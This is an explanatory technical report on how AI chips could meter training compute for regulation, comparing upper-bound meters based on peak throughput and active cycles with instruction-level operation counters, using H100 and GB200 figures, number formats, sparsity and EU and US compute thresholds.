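# Upper-bound meters and operation counters for measuring compute on AI chips

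## Training compute and the two ways to meter it

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic that chips perform to train an AI model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in floating-point form, the computer's version of scientific notation. FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures the rate. Most of this arithmetic runs on AI chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs) such as Nvidia's H100, which developers link into clusters of thousands. The largest training runs use more than 10^25 FLOP, and lawmakers have begun to attach duties to models whose training compute exceeds a threshold of this kind.

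Applying such a rule requires knowing how much arithmetic took place. Developers currently work out the figure themselves, but several researchers have proposed that the chips record it instead. A chip could do so in two ways. An upper-bound meter multiplies the chip's maximum calculation rate by the time its matrix units were busy. An operation counter adds up the operations in every arithmetic instruction the chip executes. Neither is ready for use as a governance device. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates on-chip metering as still requiring research and development, a grade for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes.

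### Why rules count operations

The EU's AI Act reserves some duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and *Recital 111* (AI Act Service Desk) explains why counting training operations helps identify them. Such risks come from particularly high capabilities, but the full range of a model's capabilities may become clear only after its release. Training compute is known earlier, and the recital describes it as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities".

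The evidence for that link is statistical. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) point to scaling laws, the regular relation between a model's training compute and its error in predicting the next piece of text. Across 231 language models, the error falls as training runs grow. The study also gives practical reasons for using training compute. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, an outsider can check hardware use without seeing the model's design, and a high figure implies a large budget, so the rule mainly affects the best-funded companies.

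The same researchers describe where the link between compute and capability weakens. Compute predicts average performance over many tasks much better than performance on any single one. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the main training phase can add specific skills for comparatively little compute, and some recent models improve their answers by calculating for longer when a user asks a question, which is not part of training. Better algorithms also reach the same capability with fewer operations over time. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", though the most appropriate one for now. A meter can make the count more trustworthy, but even an exact count would predict capability hardly better than one that is off by ten per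 cent.

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*, text as of 27 July 2026). The provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 because the lower one would catch many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. The United States had already used the higher figure in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers to tell the federal government about any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, 2025). Ansari notes that a later order revoked it in January 2025, so that reporting duty no longer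 applies.

### From self-reporting to meters

The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on general-purpose models, lets providers estimate training compute by any method, as long as they document their assumptions and the estimate is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A provider could therefore report 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith for a run that used 1.04 × 10^25.

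One common estimate, based on the model's design, counts about six operations per token of training text (a word or part of a word) for every active parameter. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Two of the six operations are for making a prediction, and four are for working out how to correct it. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues obtain 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP this way, and 4.06 × 10^25 with a more detailed calculation. Both figures count required operations, the arithmetic specified by the model's mathematical definition.

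The alternative starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak rate × training time × utilisation

Utilisation here means model FLOP utilisation (MFU), the required operations per second divided by the peak rate. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20% to 60% for language models, and this range accounts for much of the uncertainty in compute estimates. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, each with a peak near 10^15 FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. At its peak rate, a cluster of that size could execute about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 14 days. The estimate falls to 1.2 × 10^25 at 60% utilisation, which is still above the EU threshold, and to 4 × 10^24 at 20%, which is well below it. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, but developers may treat the utilisation rate as confidential.

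Regulators can make some checks without new hardware. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers report both estimates, so that a wide gap would prompt questions. The two estimates have differed by at most a factor of two, even when analysts had to guess some inputs. Erben and colleagues also suggest using cloud companies' records and protecting whistleblowers. Article 53(5) of the AI Act, as reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, leaves room for stricter measurement by letting the Commission prescribe calculation methods that make providers' documentation "comparable and verifiable". But Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the UK have all relied on self-reported figures. None of them has an independent technical way to confirm that a reported total is right or that a developer has disclosed every relevant run.

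That gap matters most between parties who do not trust each other's paperwork, such as rival states, and it is the main argument for putting a meter on the chip. In O'Gara and colleagues' scheme, the chip signs its readings with a private cryptographic key, and a verifier uses the matching public key to confirm that the readings came from that device. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining such evidence from many chips. A developer could then prove that a model's training used less than a stated total of FLOP without revealing the exact total, and the proof would need only a reliable upper bound on the compute used.

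A meter would still not produce the legal figure by itself, because the law counts operations by model and by purpose. If a developer generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best ten, the European Commission wants the compute for all 100 included. It lets providers leave out safety evaluations, discarded experiments and the recomputation of activations (intermediate results that a chip throws away to save memory and then calculates again). The chip executes all of this arithmetic in the same way. Somebody has to collect the readings from every chip in the cluster, make sure none is missing, and decide which belong to the model.

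### One matrix multiplication, two readings

Nearly all the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication, in which a chip combines two tables of numbers into a third. Multiplying a table with 10 rows and 5 columns by one with 5 rows and 6 columns gives a table with 10 rows and 6 columns, which has 60 entries. For each entry, the chip multiplies five pairs of numbers and adds each product to a running total that starts at zero, which takes five multiplications and five additions. The whole matrix multiplication therefore takes 60 × 10 = 600 operations.

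On an AI chip, tensor cores do this work. They are units that specialise in multiplying small matrices, and they run in step with the chip's clock, an electrical signal that repeats more than a billion times a second. Each repetition is a clock cycle. A tensor core with 50 small circuits, each able to do one multiplication and one addition per cycle, would have a peak throughput, the most it can execute, of 100 operations per cycle. Real tensor cores have much higher peaks, which depend on the number format, the way the chip encodes each number, and especially on how many bits the format uses. Halving the bits from 16 to 8 roughly doubles the peak rate of a chip like the H100. The European Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision, so a chip working at its 8-bit peak would approach a legal threshold about twice as fast as one working at its 16-bit peak.

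Now suppose that the 50 circuits form ten groups of five, and that each group produces one entry of the result per cycle. The result has only six columns, so six groups work and four stand idle. The unit completes one row, or 60 operations, in each cycle and finishes after ten cycles. An upper-bound meter would report:

peak throughput × active time = 100 operations per cycle × 10 cycles = 1,000 operations

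An operation counter works from the instructions. For every type of arithmetic instruction it multiplies the number of executions by the operations in each, and it adds the results together:

Σ (executions × operations per execution) = 10 × 60 = 600 operations

There is one type of instruction in this example, "compute one row", and the unit executes it ten times.

Both numbers are correct. The unit could have executed 1,000 operations in ten cycles, and it executed 600. The gap comes entirely from the four idle groups. If a programmer had padded the second table with four columns of zeros, those groups would have multiplied zeros and the chip would have executed 1,000 operations. The two meters would then have agreed, although the mathematics still required only 600. An operation counter records all executed operations, including padding and any repeated work.

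The upper-bound formula resembles the hardware estimate that developers already use, but it fixes utilisation at 100% and counts only active time instead of the full length of the training run. Active time depends on which part of the chip is being timed. If the chip had spent another 15 cycles fetching the tables from memory before the tensor core could start, a meter that timed the whole chip would read 100 × 25 = 2,500 operations. A meter that timed only the tensor core would still read 1,000. That reading is a valid upper bound as long as the peak figure is high enough for the format in use and the timer misses no active cycle.

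Erben and colleagues already recommend a similar tactic in ordinary reporting when several programs share a GPU and use different number formats. Because the usual utilisation statistics cannot separate the programs, they advise the developer to assume that all the work used the smallest format, which has a higher peak throughput. This may overstate the total, which they accept because the rule is meant to find models that might be risky.

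### What published proposals would meter

Chips already have performance counters, which are registers that record events such as memory accesses and arithmetic operations so that engineers can find out why a program runs slowly. Ansari lists floating-point operations, instructions, data traffic and power among the quantities an H100 tracks. But O'Gara and colleagues point out that users can control and reset these counters. A governance meter would have to prevent users from changing its readings.

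O'Gara and colleagues also list the quantities a secure meter might record and the kind of work each would indicate, in a table adapted from Kulp and colleagues (2024). The first two columns below follow that table, and the third relates each quantity to the two meters.

| Quantity | Work it indicates | Relation to the two meters |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of floating-point arithmetic units | High-accuracy matrix multiplication | Operation counter, after multiplying by operations per use |
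| Uses of integer arithmetic units | High-speed matrix multiplication | Operation counter extended to whole-number arithmetic |
| Volume of memory transfers | Movement of model weights, activations and batches of data | Neither |
| Volume of transfers between chips (for example over Nvidia's NVLink) | Distributed training and distributed inference | Neither |
| Volume of transfers over PCIe, a standard link inside a server | Saving copies of the model, distributed training, batches of data | Neither |
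| Energy in joules | Hardware utilisation | Neither, unless one assumes a number of operations per joule |
| Clock cycles | Hardware utilisation | Upper-bound meter, after multiplying by peak throughput |

In 2024, James Petrie proposed a design for chips that need a licence to keep running. According to O'Gara and colleagues, he favours clock cycles as a single measure because they are relatively easy to track, carry a lower risk of tampering and are a good proxy for the number of operations in training. A plain count of cycles is cruder than the upper-bound meter in the example above, which counts only the cycles when the tensor cores are executing instructions. O'Gara and colleagues include both tensor core usage and the number of arithmetic operations among the things a secure meter should be able to count. They see some value in recording several quantities at once, since redundant measurements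 would reduce the risk from tampering. They leave which quantities to choose and how to meter them securely as open research questions.

Three criteria matter in choosing between the two meters. The first is how simple the hardware is, meaning how much circuitry a meter needs and how much it has to record about each instruction, because auditors would have to check every part of it. The second is resistance to undercounting, because a reading that is too low, whether by accident or by an operator's design, could let a training run pass a threshold unnoticed. The third is the burden of overestimating harmless work. If the limit in the matrix example were 800 operations, the operation counter's reading would be within the limit but the upper-bound meter's would exceed it, and someone would then have to spend time or money showing that the job had complied.

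## How peak throughput times active time gives an upper bound

The upper bound in the matrix example was valid because the meter used the correct peak throughput and its timer counted every active cycle. On a real chip, some arithmetic may also happen outside the unit the meter times.

### The premises of the bound

The argument that a reading is an upper bound therefore has three premises:

- The metered unit never executes more operations in a cycle than the meter's peak figure.
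- The activity signal is on in every cycle in which the unit computes.
- All the arithmetic relevant to the rule passes through the metered unit.

Let P be the peak number of operations per cycle, and let wᵢ be the number the unit executes in cycle i. Let aᵢ be 1 if the activity signal is on in that cycle and 0 if it is off. In an active cycle, wᵢ is at most P. In an inactive one, it is zero. So wᵢ ≤ P × aᵢ in every cycle, and adding up all the cycles gives:

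executed operations = Σ wᵢ ≤ P × Σ aᵢ = peak throughput × active cycles

The bound is still valid if the signal stays on while the unit is idle. The extra time only makes the reading higher, so a designer who is unsure whether to include some kind of cycle can safely include it.

Each premise can fail on its own. Suppose the meter in the matrix example used a peak of 50 operations per cycle because someone had counted a multiplication and an addition as one operation. It would read 500, although the chip executed 600. With the correct peak, the meter would still read 500 if its timer missed five of the ten active cycles. It would also read 500 if the program computed five of the ten rows on other circuits, because the tensor core would be active for only five cycles.

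A failed premise does not always make the reading too low. If the timer in the example missed four cycles, the meter would still read 600, which is high enough because the idle circuits had left 400 operations of slack. A job that kept all 50 circuits busy would leave no slack, so missing one cycle would put the reading below the true figure. These errors therefore matter most for well-tuned programs, which leave few circuits idle.

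A timer can easily miss activity, as Nvidia's monitoring software for data centres shows. Nvidia's *Profiling* explains that the software reports averages over an interval, one second by default, rather than recording every cycle. Some chips cannot collect certain measurements together, so the software samples them in turn, which can return zeros at high sampling rates. Engineers also have to pause collection when they use certain other performance tools, and the software then reports blanks for every chip it monitors on that server. These limitations do little harm when the aim is to find an underused chip, but a governance meter would need a running total of active cycles, or a rule that any missing interval counts as fully active.

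### What counts as active

The loosest meaning of "active" is that the chip has power. A meter could then multiply peak throughput by the time since someone switched the chip on. Nvidia's software measures three narrower kinds of activity:

- Graphics engine activity is the fraction of time in which any part of the graphics or compute engines was busy.
- SM activity refers to the chip's streaming multiprocessors, the processor blocks that contain its arithmetic circuits. It is the fraction of time in which a block held at least one warp, a group of 32 threads that run together, averaged over all blocks.
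- Tensor activity is the fraction of cycles in which the tensor cores' pipeline was active.

A tensor core can work only while its processor block holds a warp, a block can hold a warp only while the compute engine is busy, and the engine can be busy only while the chip has power. A narrower measure of active time can therefore exclude idle time without excluding any tensor-core work, so with the same peak figure, the upper bound falls or stays the same as the measure narrows.

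How far the bound falls depends on the job. Engine activity excludes the gaps between jobs, which powered time includes. SM activity also excludes unused parts of the chip. In one of Nvidia's examples, a program that occupies a fifth of the blocks for the whole interval has an SM activity of 0.2, whereas its engine activity would be 1. Tensor activity also excludes the time that warps spend waiting for data, which Nvidia counts as active in the SM measure. The table applies all four measures to an invented hour on a chip with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s.

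| Meaning of "active" | Share of the hour | Upper-bound reading |
|---|---|---|
| Chip powered | 100% | 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP |
| Any engine busy | 90% | 3.2 × 10^18 FLOP |
| Processor block occupied (average over blocks) | 70% | 2.5 × 10^18 FLOP |
| Tensor cores executing | 40% | 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP |

The three readings differ little when a program only multiplies matrices. Nvidia demonstrates its software with a test program that loads the tensor cores of an A100, the predecessor of the H100, as heavily as it can. Engine activity settles at about 97% and tensor activity at about 93%. The A100 has a rated peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s (TFLOP/s) for 16-bit numbers, so the readings would correspond to 312 TFLOP/s for powered time, 303 for engine activity and 290 for tensor activity. The test program reported about 253 TFLOP/s. A clock running below its rated speed could account for much of the remaining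 gap, since all three readings assume the rated speed.

Because tensor activity is an average over the chip, a value of 0.2 can mean that a fifth of the blocks worked all the time or that all of them worked a fifth of the time. The bound is the same in both cases, since it depends only on the total number of active cycles across the blocks. However, the signal must count every cycle in which the pipeline is active, not just those in which an instruction arrives. According to Nvidia, 100% tensor activity is equivalent to issuing a tensor instruction every other cycle, so a timer that counted only instruction arrivals would miss half the active time.

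Timing only the tensor cores gives the tightest bound of the four, but it leaves out arithmetic elsewhere on the chip. Each H100 processor block also contains CUDA cores, general-purpose circuits for tasks such as adding up lists of numbers. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, a study by Nvidia engineers (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), reports that the CUDA cores in a block can execute 256 operations per cycle on 32-bit numbers, compared with 4,096 on 16-bit numbers for its tensor cores. The engineers treat the omission as negligible because matrix multiplication accounts for 99.8% of the operations in a typical layer of a transformer, the design behind most language models.

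For ordinary training that is a reasonable approximation, but a strict bound on all floating-point arithmetic would need an allowance for the CUDA cores. Nvidia's preliminary H100 specifications list their 16-bit peak as twice their 32-bit peak, which implies 512 operations per block per cycle. A meter could add 512 operations to the tensor-core figure for every cycle in which a block holds a warp. The two figures have to be added because both kinds of circuit can work at the same time. The allowance would raise the reading by 12.5% if the chip's tensor cores were always active, and by a larger proportion if they were often idle.

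### Deriving the peak figure

Peak throughput is the product of three numbers: how many processor blocks the chip has, how many operations each block can execute per cycle, and how many cycles the clock completes per second. An H100 has 132 blocks with four tensor cores each. As *peak flops* explains, each tensor core can do 512 combined multiply-and-add steps per cycle on 16-bit numbers. That makes 1,024 operations per tensor core and 4,096 per block. For the whole chip:

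132 × 4,096 = 540,672 operations per cycle

540,672 × 1,830 million cycles per second = 989 TFLOP/s

The result matches Nvidia's published peak for the SXM version, which plugs into a specialised server board. Pedersen and colleagues derive the peak of the newer GB200 in the same way. It has 148 blocks, each block can execute 8,192 operations per cycle in FP16, and the maximum clock speed is 2,062 MHz:

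148 × 8,192 × 2,062 million = 2,500 TFLOP/s

This also agrees with the published figure. However, they found no public document that gives a separate clock speed for the GB200's tensor cores, so they used the maximum clock speed of the processor blocks as a whole.

The H100 has two maximum clock speeds, so its calculated peak depends on which one is used. Its processor blocks can run at up to 1,980 MHz, but Pedersen and colleagues give a maximum of 1,830 MHz for tensor-core work in TF32, FP16, BF16 and FP8. Using the higher speed gives a peak of 1,071 TFLOP/s, about 8% above the rated one. Engineers measuring a program's efficiency should use 1,830 MHz, since 1,980 MHz would make every program look slightly less efficient than it is. For an upper bound, however, 1,830 MHz is safe only if the hardware enforces that limit whenever the tensor cores are working. If it doesn't, a meter based on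 1,830 MHz could miss up to 7.6% of the operations. Using 1,980 MHz avoids this risk.

The version of the H100 that fits a standard PCIe slot has a similar discrepancy. In *How to calculate the Tensor Core FP16 performance of H100?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a user tried to reproduce that version's published figures from its 114 blocks. The maximum clock speed of 1,755 MHz gives 819 TFLOP/s in FP16, but the published figure is 756, which matches a speed of 1,620 MHz. Two chips sold as the H100 therefore have different numbers of blocks and clock limits, so a meter needs the figures for the exact version it is built into.

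Published peaks are not always maximums. *peak flops* notes that, for a standard supercomputer benchmark, Nvidia has calculated the A100's peak from a clock speed of 1,305 MHz, which the chip can sustain within its power limit. The A100's maximum clock speed is 1,410 MHz. The resulting peak may be fairer for comparing supercomputers, but it is about 7% too low for an upper bound.

### Seconds or cycles

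A meter can measure active time in seconds or in clock cycles. The two formulas are:

seconds-based reading = operations per cycle × rated clock speed × active seconds

cycle-based reading = operations per cycle × active cycles

They agree only when the clock runs exactly at its rated speed, and under heavy load the chip usually lowers its clock to limit power and heat. Pedersen and colleagues sampled an H100's clock a thousand times a second while the chip repeatedly multiplied two 16,384-by-16,384 matrices of 16-bit numbers. The clock speed varied between about 1,201 and 1,558 MHz and averaged 1,352 MHz.

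If the tensor cores had been active for 100 seconds at that average speed, a seconds-based meter using 1,830 MHz would have read 9.9 × 10^16 operations, and a cycle-based meter would have read 7.3 × 10^16. The first reading is 35% higher entirely because it includes cycles that never happened. With the more cautious assumption of 1,980 MHz, the excess would be 46%.

A seconds-based reading also varies with conditions unrelated to the amount of arithmetic. A reply in *H100 PCIe hgemm cannot reach peak performance*, another thread on the same forum, points out that the numbers being multiplied can affect how much power a multiplication draws, and therefore how fast it runs. If a chip slows its clock, the same multiplication takes more seconds but roughly the same number of tensor-core cycles. Poor cooling would raise the reading in the same way.

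The choice between counting seconds and counting cycles matters more when the clock runs above its rated speed. The user who started that thread reported a clock speed of 1.75 GHz and more than 700 TFLOP/s when multiplying matrices that contained only zeros. That throughput was still below the published peak of 756 TFLOP/s, but the clock was about 8% faster than the 1,620 MHz behind that peak. If the tensor cores had been full in every cycle at that speed, they would have executed 817 TFLOP/s, and a reading based on seconds would have been too low. A reading based on cycles would have remained valid, because a faster clock produces more cycles to count. This is one user's report and not a controlled test, but a designer would have to rule out this kind of undercount before relying on seconds.

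A tool can also use the measured clock speed to calculate the peak itself. In *Discrepancy in Tensor Core FP16 Performance Ceiling on H100 SXM*, a user asks why Nvidia's profiling tool shows a maximum of about 700 TFLOP/s when the datasheet suggests a much higher one. According to the answer, the tool calculates the maximum from the clock speed it measured during the test. A maximum of 700 TFLOP/s corresponds to roughly 1,295 MHz. That maximum is correct for the test, but it could be too low as a fixed rate for a meter that runs for months.

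Pedersen and colleagues already estimate hardware utilisation in a way that resembles the cycle-based method:

utilisation = tensor activity × (actual clock speed ÷ rated clock speed)

Multiplying this utilisation by peak throughput gives an estimate of operations per second. The rated clock speed cancels out because it is a factor in the peak and a divisor in the utilisation formula. This leaves operations per cycle × tensor activity × actual clock speed, which is the cycle-based reading for one second. The result is an estimate because Nvidia's tools average tensor activity over the whole interval but report the clock speed at a single moment. A meter that added one to a total in every active cycle would not need the clock speed, but it would have to count cycles of the clock that drives the tensor cores, since counting those of a slower clock would miss some of the work.

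### Mixed number formats

The number of operations per cycle depends on the number format, so even a perfect count of cycles does not determine the number of operations. Tensor activity does not show the format, because the signal is on whenever the tensor cores are multiplying, whether the numbers are 16-bit or 4-bit. The table gives the rated peaks for the H100 and GB200. NVFP4 is Nvidia's version of FP4. The last column shows how much a meter that cannot distinguish formats would overstate work that fills the tensor cores completely.

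| Chip | Format | Bits | Peak (TFLOP/s) | Peak × bits | Reading ÷ executed operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | TF32 | 32 | 495 | 15,800 | 4 |
| H100 | BF16 or FP16 | 16 | 989 | 15,800 | 2 |
| H100 | FP8 | 8 | 1,979 | 15,800 | 1 |
| GB200 | TF32 | 32 | 1,250 | 40,000 | 8 |
| GB200 | BF16 or FP16 | 16 | 2,500 | 40,000 | 4 |
| GB200 | FP8 | 8 | 5,000 | 40,000 | 2 |
| GB200 | NVFP4 | 4 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 1 |

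Such a meter must use the peak rate of the chip's fastest number format, since a lower rate could understate the total. It would therefore count each BF16 operation as two on an H100 and as four on a GB200. For a BF16 training run on GB200s, the meter could read 10^25 FLOP when the chips had executed only 2.5 × 10^24. The peak rate also covers integer arithmetic, since Nvidia's definition of tensor activity includes integer instructions and the H100's peak for 8-bit integers is the same as for FP8.

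Most large runs mix formats. Suppose a job on a GB200 executes equal numbers of operations in BF16, FP8 and NVFP4, all at full speed. If the NVFP4 part takes one hour, the FP8 part takes two and the BF16 part takes four. A meter that applied the NVFP4 rate to all seven hours would report seven hours' worth of NVFP4 operations instead of three, or 2.3 times the true figure.

Pedersen and colleagues had to deal with such a mixture when they monitored a training run on 6,144 GB200s. They calculated an average peak in which each format's share of the operations determines its weight:

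effective peak = total operations ÷ Σ (operations in each format ÷ peak for that format)

For the equal mixture above, this comes to about 4,290 TFLOP/s, which would make the upper bound exact. An engineer who already knows the mixture can use this rate. But a regulator would have to get the number of operations in each format from the developer, which is part of what the meter was supposed to establish.

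During the same run, the engineers sometimes switched from the mixture to BF16 alone while fixing problems. Each chip's throughput stayed roughly constant, but utilisation rose because the tensor cores needed more active cycles to do the same number of operations in BF16. A meter that always used the NVFP4 rate would have recorded an increase in computing when there was none.

A more precise meter could count active cycles separately for each format and multiply each count by that format's peak throughput. This would remove the factors of two and four, but the meter would have to record the format of every tensor instruction. It would have to get the format from the hardware, because software settings don't reliably show it. Pedersen and colleagues found that cuBLAS, Nvidia's standard library for matrix multiplication, sometimes carries out TF32 work with programs that rely heavily on the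 16-bit circuits.

### Weighting operations by bits

US export controls handle number formats differently. They classify AI chips partly by total processing performance (TPP), which the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

Total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions, and the factor of two counts each step as two operations. The bit length is that of the longest number entering the multiplication. Exporters add up the values for all the processing units on a chip, and if the chip supports several formats, they use the one that gives the highest TPP. One licensing threshold is a TPP of 4,800, which a chip can reach with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. Companies applying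 for a licence to export AI chips must still state the chips' TPP, according to CustomsMobile, whose copy of the regulations dates from August 2026.

The "Peak × bits" column in the table above shows this measure for each format. It is constant for each chip because the peak rate doubles whenever the number of bits halves. TF32 is a partial exception because its numbers occupy 32 bits in memory, but only 19 of those bits carry information. A bit length of 19 would give the H100 a score of about 9,400 instead of 15,800. Using 32 bits ensures that the constant remains an upper bound.

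An upper-bound meter could use this regularity by reporting bit-weighted operations. Whatever the format, each active cycle would add 540,672 × 16, or about 8.65 million, to the count on an H100 and 19.4 million on a GB200. The meter would not need to record formats, and using BF16 would carry no penalty.

Measurements by Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the regularity roughly holds in practice. On a GB200, they found that large matrix multiplications ran 1.78 times as fast in BF16 as in TF32, 3.27 times as fast in FP8 and 6.10 times as fast in NVFP4. The speedups predicted from tensor activity and clock speed alone would be 1.85, 3.51 and 6.75. Dividing the measured speedups by the predicted ones shows that, per active cycle, the chip did 96% as much bit-weighted work in BF16 as in TF32, 93% as much in FP8 and 90% as much in NVFP4. Part of the shortfall comes from extra steps that the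 smallest formats need to keep their numbers within range.

The EU threshold is set in operations, not bits, so a bit-weighted reading has to be divided by the number of bits in the format. If the format is unknown, the only safe divisor is the smallest number of bits the chip supports. On an H100, dividing 8.65 million by 8 gives about 1.08 million operations per cycle. This equals the FP8 peak, so BF16 work would again count double.

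Bit-weighting would therefore solve the problem only if lawmakers expressed the threshold in bit-weighted operations. If they converted 10^25 operations at 16 bits, the limit would be 1.6 × 10^26. A developer could then execute 2 × 10^25 operations in FP8, or 4 × 10^25 in NVFP4, before reaching it. Such a rule would treat equal amounts of tensor-core time on the same chip equally, but developers who train in smaller formats could do more arithmetic. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much an operation in a small format contributes to a model's capabilities compared with one in a larger format, which TPP was not designed to measure.

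### Structured sparsity

Chip specifications often give a second peak, twice as high, for tables with structured sparsity, meaning that two of every four values are zero. Multiplying by zero adds nothing to the result, so the tensor core skips those values and finishes in about half the time. In Nvidia's preliminary specifications, structured sparsity raises the H100's FP16 peak from 1,000 to 2,000 TFLOP/s and its FP8 peak from 2,000 to 4,000.

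Suppose a chip has to multiply four pairs of numbers and add the products to a running total. Without sparsity, it executes four multiplications and four additions, or eight operations. If two of the values are zeros in the right pattern, it can skip the operations on them and execute only four. Nvidia's higher figure still counts all eight, although, as *peak flops* points out, the chip does not do twice as much arithmetic.

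The ordinary peak is therefore high enough to bound executed operations, and the doubled peak would only loosen the bound. An H100 meter that used the doubled FP8 peak for everything would count BF16 work four times instead of twice. The doubled peak would be necessary only if a rule also counted the operations that the chip skips, as it might if a developer calculated training compute from the full size of the matrices. The US export rule avoids this ambiguity by specifying that TPP refers to dense matrices, meaning calculations without sparsity. A compute threshold enforced by meters would also need to specify whether skipped operations count.

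## What counting executed operations involves

Skipped zeros also complicate an operation counter, which has to assign a number of operations to every arithmetic instruction. That number depends partly on rules someone has to choose. An upper-bound meter can ignore what each instruction does because it needs only a maximum.

### Counting one instruction

A program reaches the chip as a stream of instructions. Many of them only move data, calculate memory addresses or choose which instruction comes next, and an operation counter ignores those. For each arithmetic instruction, the counter has to:

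1. recognise the type of instruction;
2. read the dimensions of the tables it multiplies and their number format;
3. look up how many operations that combination contains;
4. add the number to a running total.

Pedersen and colleagues describe a typical matrix instruction, which Nvidia introduced with the A100. Its dimensions are 16×8×16. It multiplies a table with 16 rows and 16 columns by one with 16 rows and 8 columns, and adds the product to an existing table with 16 rows and 8 columns. The result has 128 entries, and each needs 16 multiplications and 16 additions. The counter therefore adds:

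2 × 16 × 8 × 16 = 4,096 operations

A matrix instruction with dimensions M×N×K performs 2 × M × N × K operations. The table shows the operation count for an invented program that uses two kinds of matrix instruction and one ordinary multiply-and-add, which the CUDA cores execute in 32 threads at once.

| Instruction | Format | Executions | Operations per execution | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
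| 16×8×16 matrix multiplication | BF16 | 1 million | 4,096 | 4.096 billion |
| 16×8×32 matrix multiplication | FP8 | 0.5 million | 8,192 | 4.096 billion |
| Multiply-and-add in 32 threads | 32-bit | 2 million | 64 | 0.128 billion |

The total is 8.32 billion operations. A counter that covered only the tensor cores would count 8.192 billion, about 1.5% less. Counting instructions without looking up how many operations each one performs would be useless here, because the CUDA-core instruction runs most often but contributes the fewest operations.

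The counter also has to account for how many threads share an instruction. According to Nvidia's *Warp-Level MMA Instructions Programming Guide*, a whole warp of 32 threads issues one matrix instruction together, so a counter that added the instruction's 4,096 operations for every thread would record 131,072. On Blackwell, the chip generation that includes the GB200, a newer kind of matrix instruction needs only one thread to issue it. According to Nvidia's *tcgen05 MMA Programming Guide*, two neighbouring groups of threads can also execute one such instruction jointly, which doubles the size of the tables. A counter that used the size for a single group would then record half of the operations, while one that added the doubled size once for each group would record twice as many as the chip had executed.

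The number of floating-point operations in a matrix instruction varies by instruction variant and chip design, according to an answer in *Number of floating point operations in one HMMA instruction*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum. Nvidia has also added formats to the warp-level instructions over time, including FP8 and a version of FP4. The lookup table therefore has to grow with each generation, and an instruction missing from it would add nothing to the total.

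Even the last step takes some planning, because the totals are so large. If a 64-bit register counted single operations, an H100 working at its 16-bit peak would fill it in about five hours. AMD's *MI300 and MI200 Series performance counters and metrics* describes counters that record matrix operations in units of 512, so an instruction with 4,096 operations would add eight to the count. At the H100's rate, a 64-bit register counting in these units would take about 110 days to fill.

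### What existing counters report

Nvidia and AMD chips already do much of this counting, although both companies designed their counters for tuning software.

On Nvidia chips, the profiling tool Nsight Compute can report how many operations the tensor cores executed. *Tensor Core Flops*, another thread on the company's forum, lists the counts available for the RTX 3090 graphics card, which cover BF16, FP16, TF32 and 64-bit floating-point numbers, as well as integers of 1, 4 and 8 bits. Most of these formats have separate counts with sparsity on and off. FP8 is absent because the card's tensor cores do not support it, but Pedersen and colleagues collected counts for FP8 on H100s and for NVFP4 on GB200s.

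Their results suggest that the counts are precise. For individual matrix multiplications, they predicted the number of executed operations from the way the program divided up the matrices, and compared the prediction with the reading from Nsight Compute. For nvJet, the family of programs that Nvidia's library chose for most well-aligned matrices, the two differed by less than 1,000 operations in every case they tested, which is fewer than a single 16×8×16 instruction contains. But these were simple programs with known dimensions, and nobody was trying to falsify the count.

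The tensor-core counts leave out arithmetic on the CUDA cores, which needs separate counters. Access to the tensor-core counts also depends on the software that reads them. The user who started the thread could not find them in Nsight Compute 2025.2.1, while the reply lists them from version 2025.3. Nsight Compute profiles one program at a time and slows it down, so it cannot supply a running total for a training run that lasts months.

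AMD's counters also separate matrix operations by number format. For the MI200 and MI300 series, AMD lists counters for 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit floating-point numbers and for 8-bit integers. It lists none for FP8, although *System Speed-of-Light* describes a figure for FP8 matrix operations that AMD's profiling software reports on the MI300. AMD notes that preliminary validation of the listed counters is still in progress, and that some of its chips have no operation counts.

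For a newer series of chips, AMD's *MI350 Series performance counters* lists a single count for matrix operations on 4-bit and 6-bit numbers combined. The counters for ordinary floating-point arithmetic on those chips exclude matrix instructions, so anyone who wants a chip-wide total has to add several readings. Neither company's counters distinguish useful arithmetic from padding, or a first calculation from a repeated one.

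### What counts as an operation

Two accurate counters can give different totals for the same program if they use different counting rules. AMD's *Pipeline metrics* sets out the rules its profiling software uses for arithmetic outside the matrix units. An addition, a multiplication or a more complicated function such as a square root counts as one operation, and a combined multiply-and-add counts as two. AMD's data-centre chips run threads in groups of 64, so a single multiply-and-add instruction counts as 128 operations across the group.

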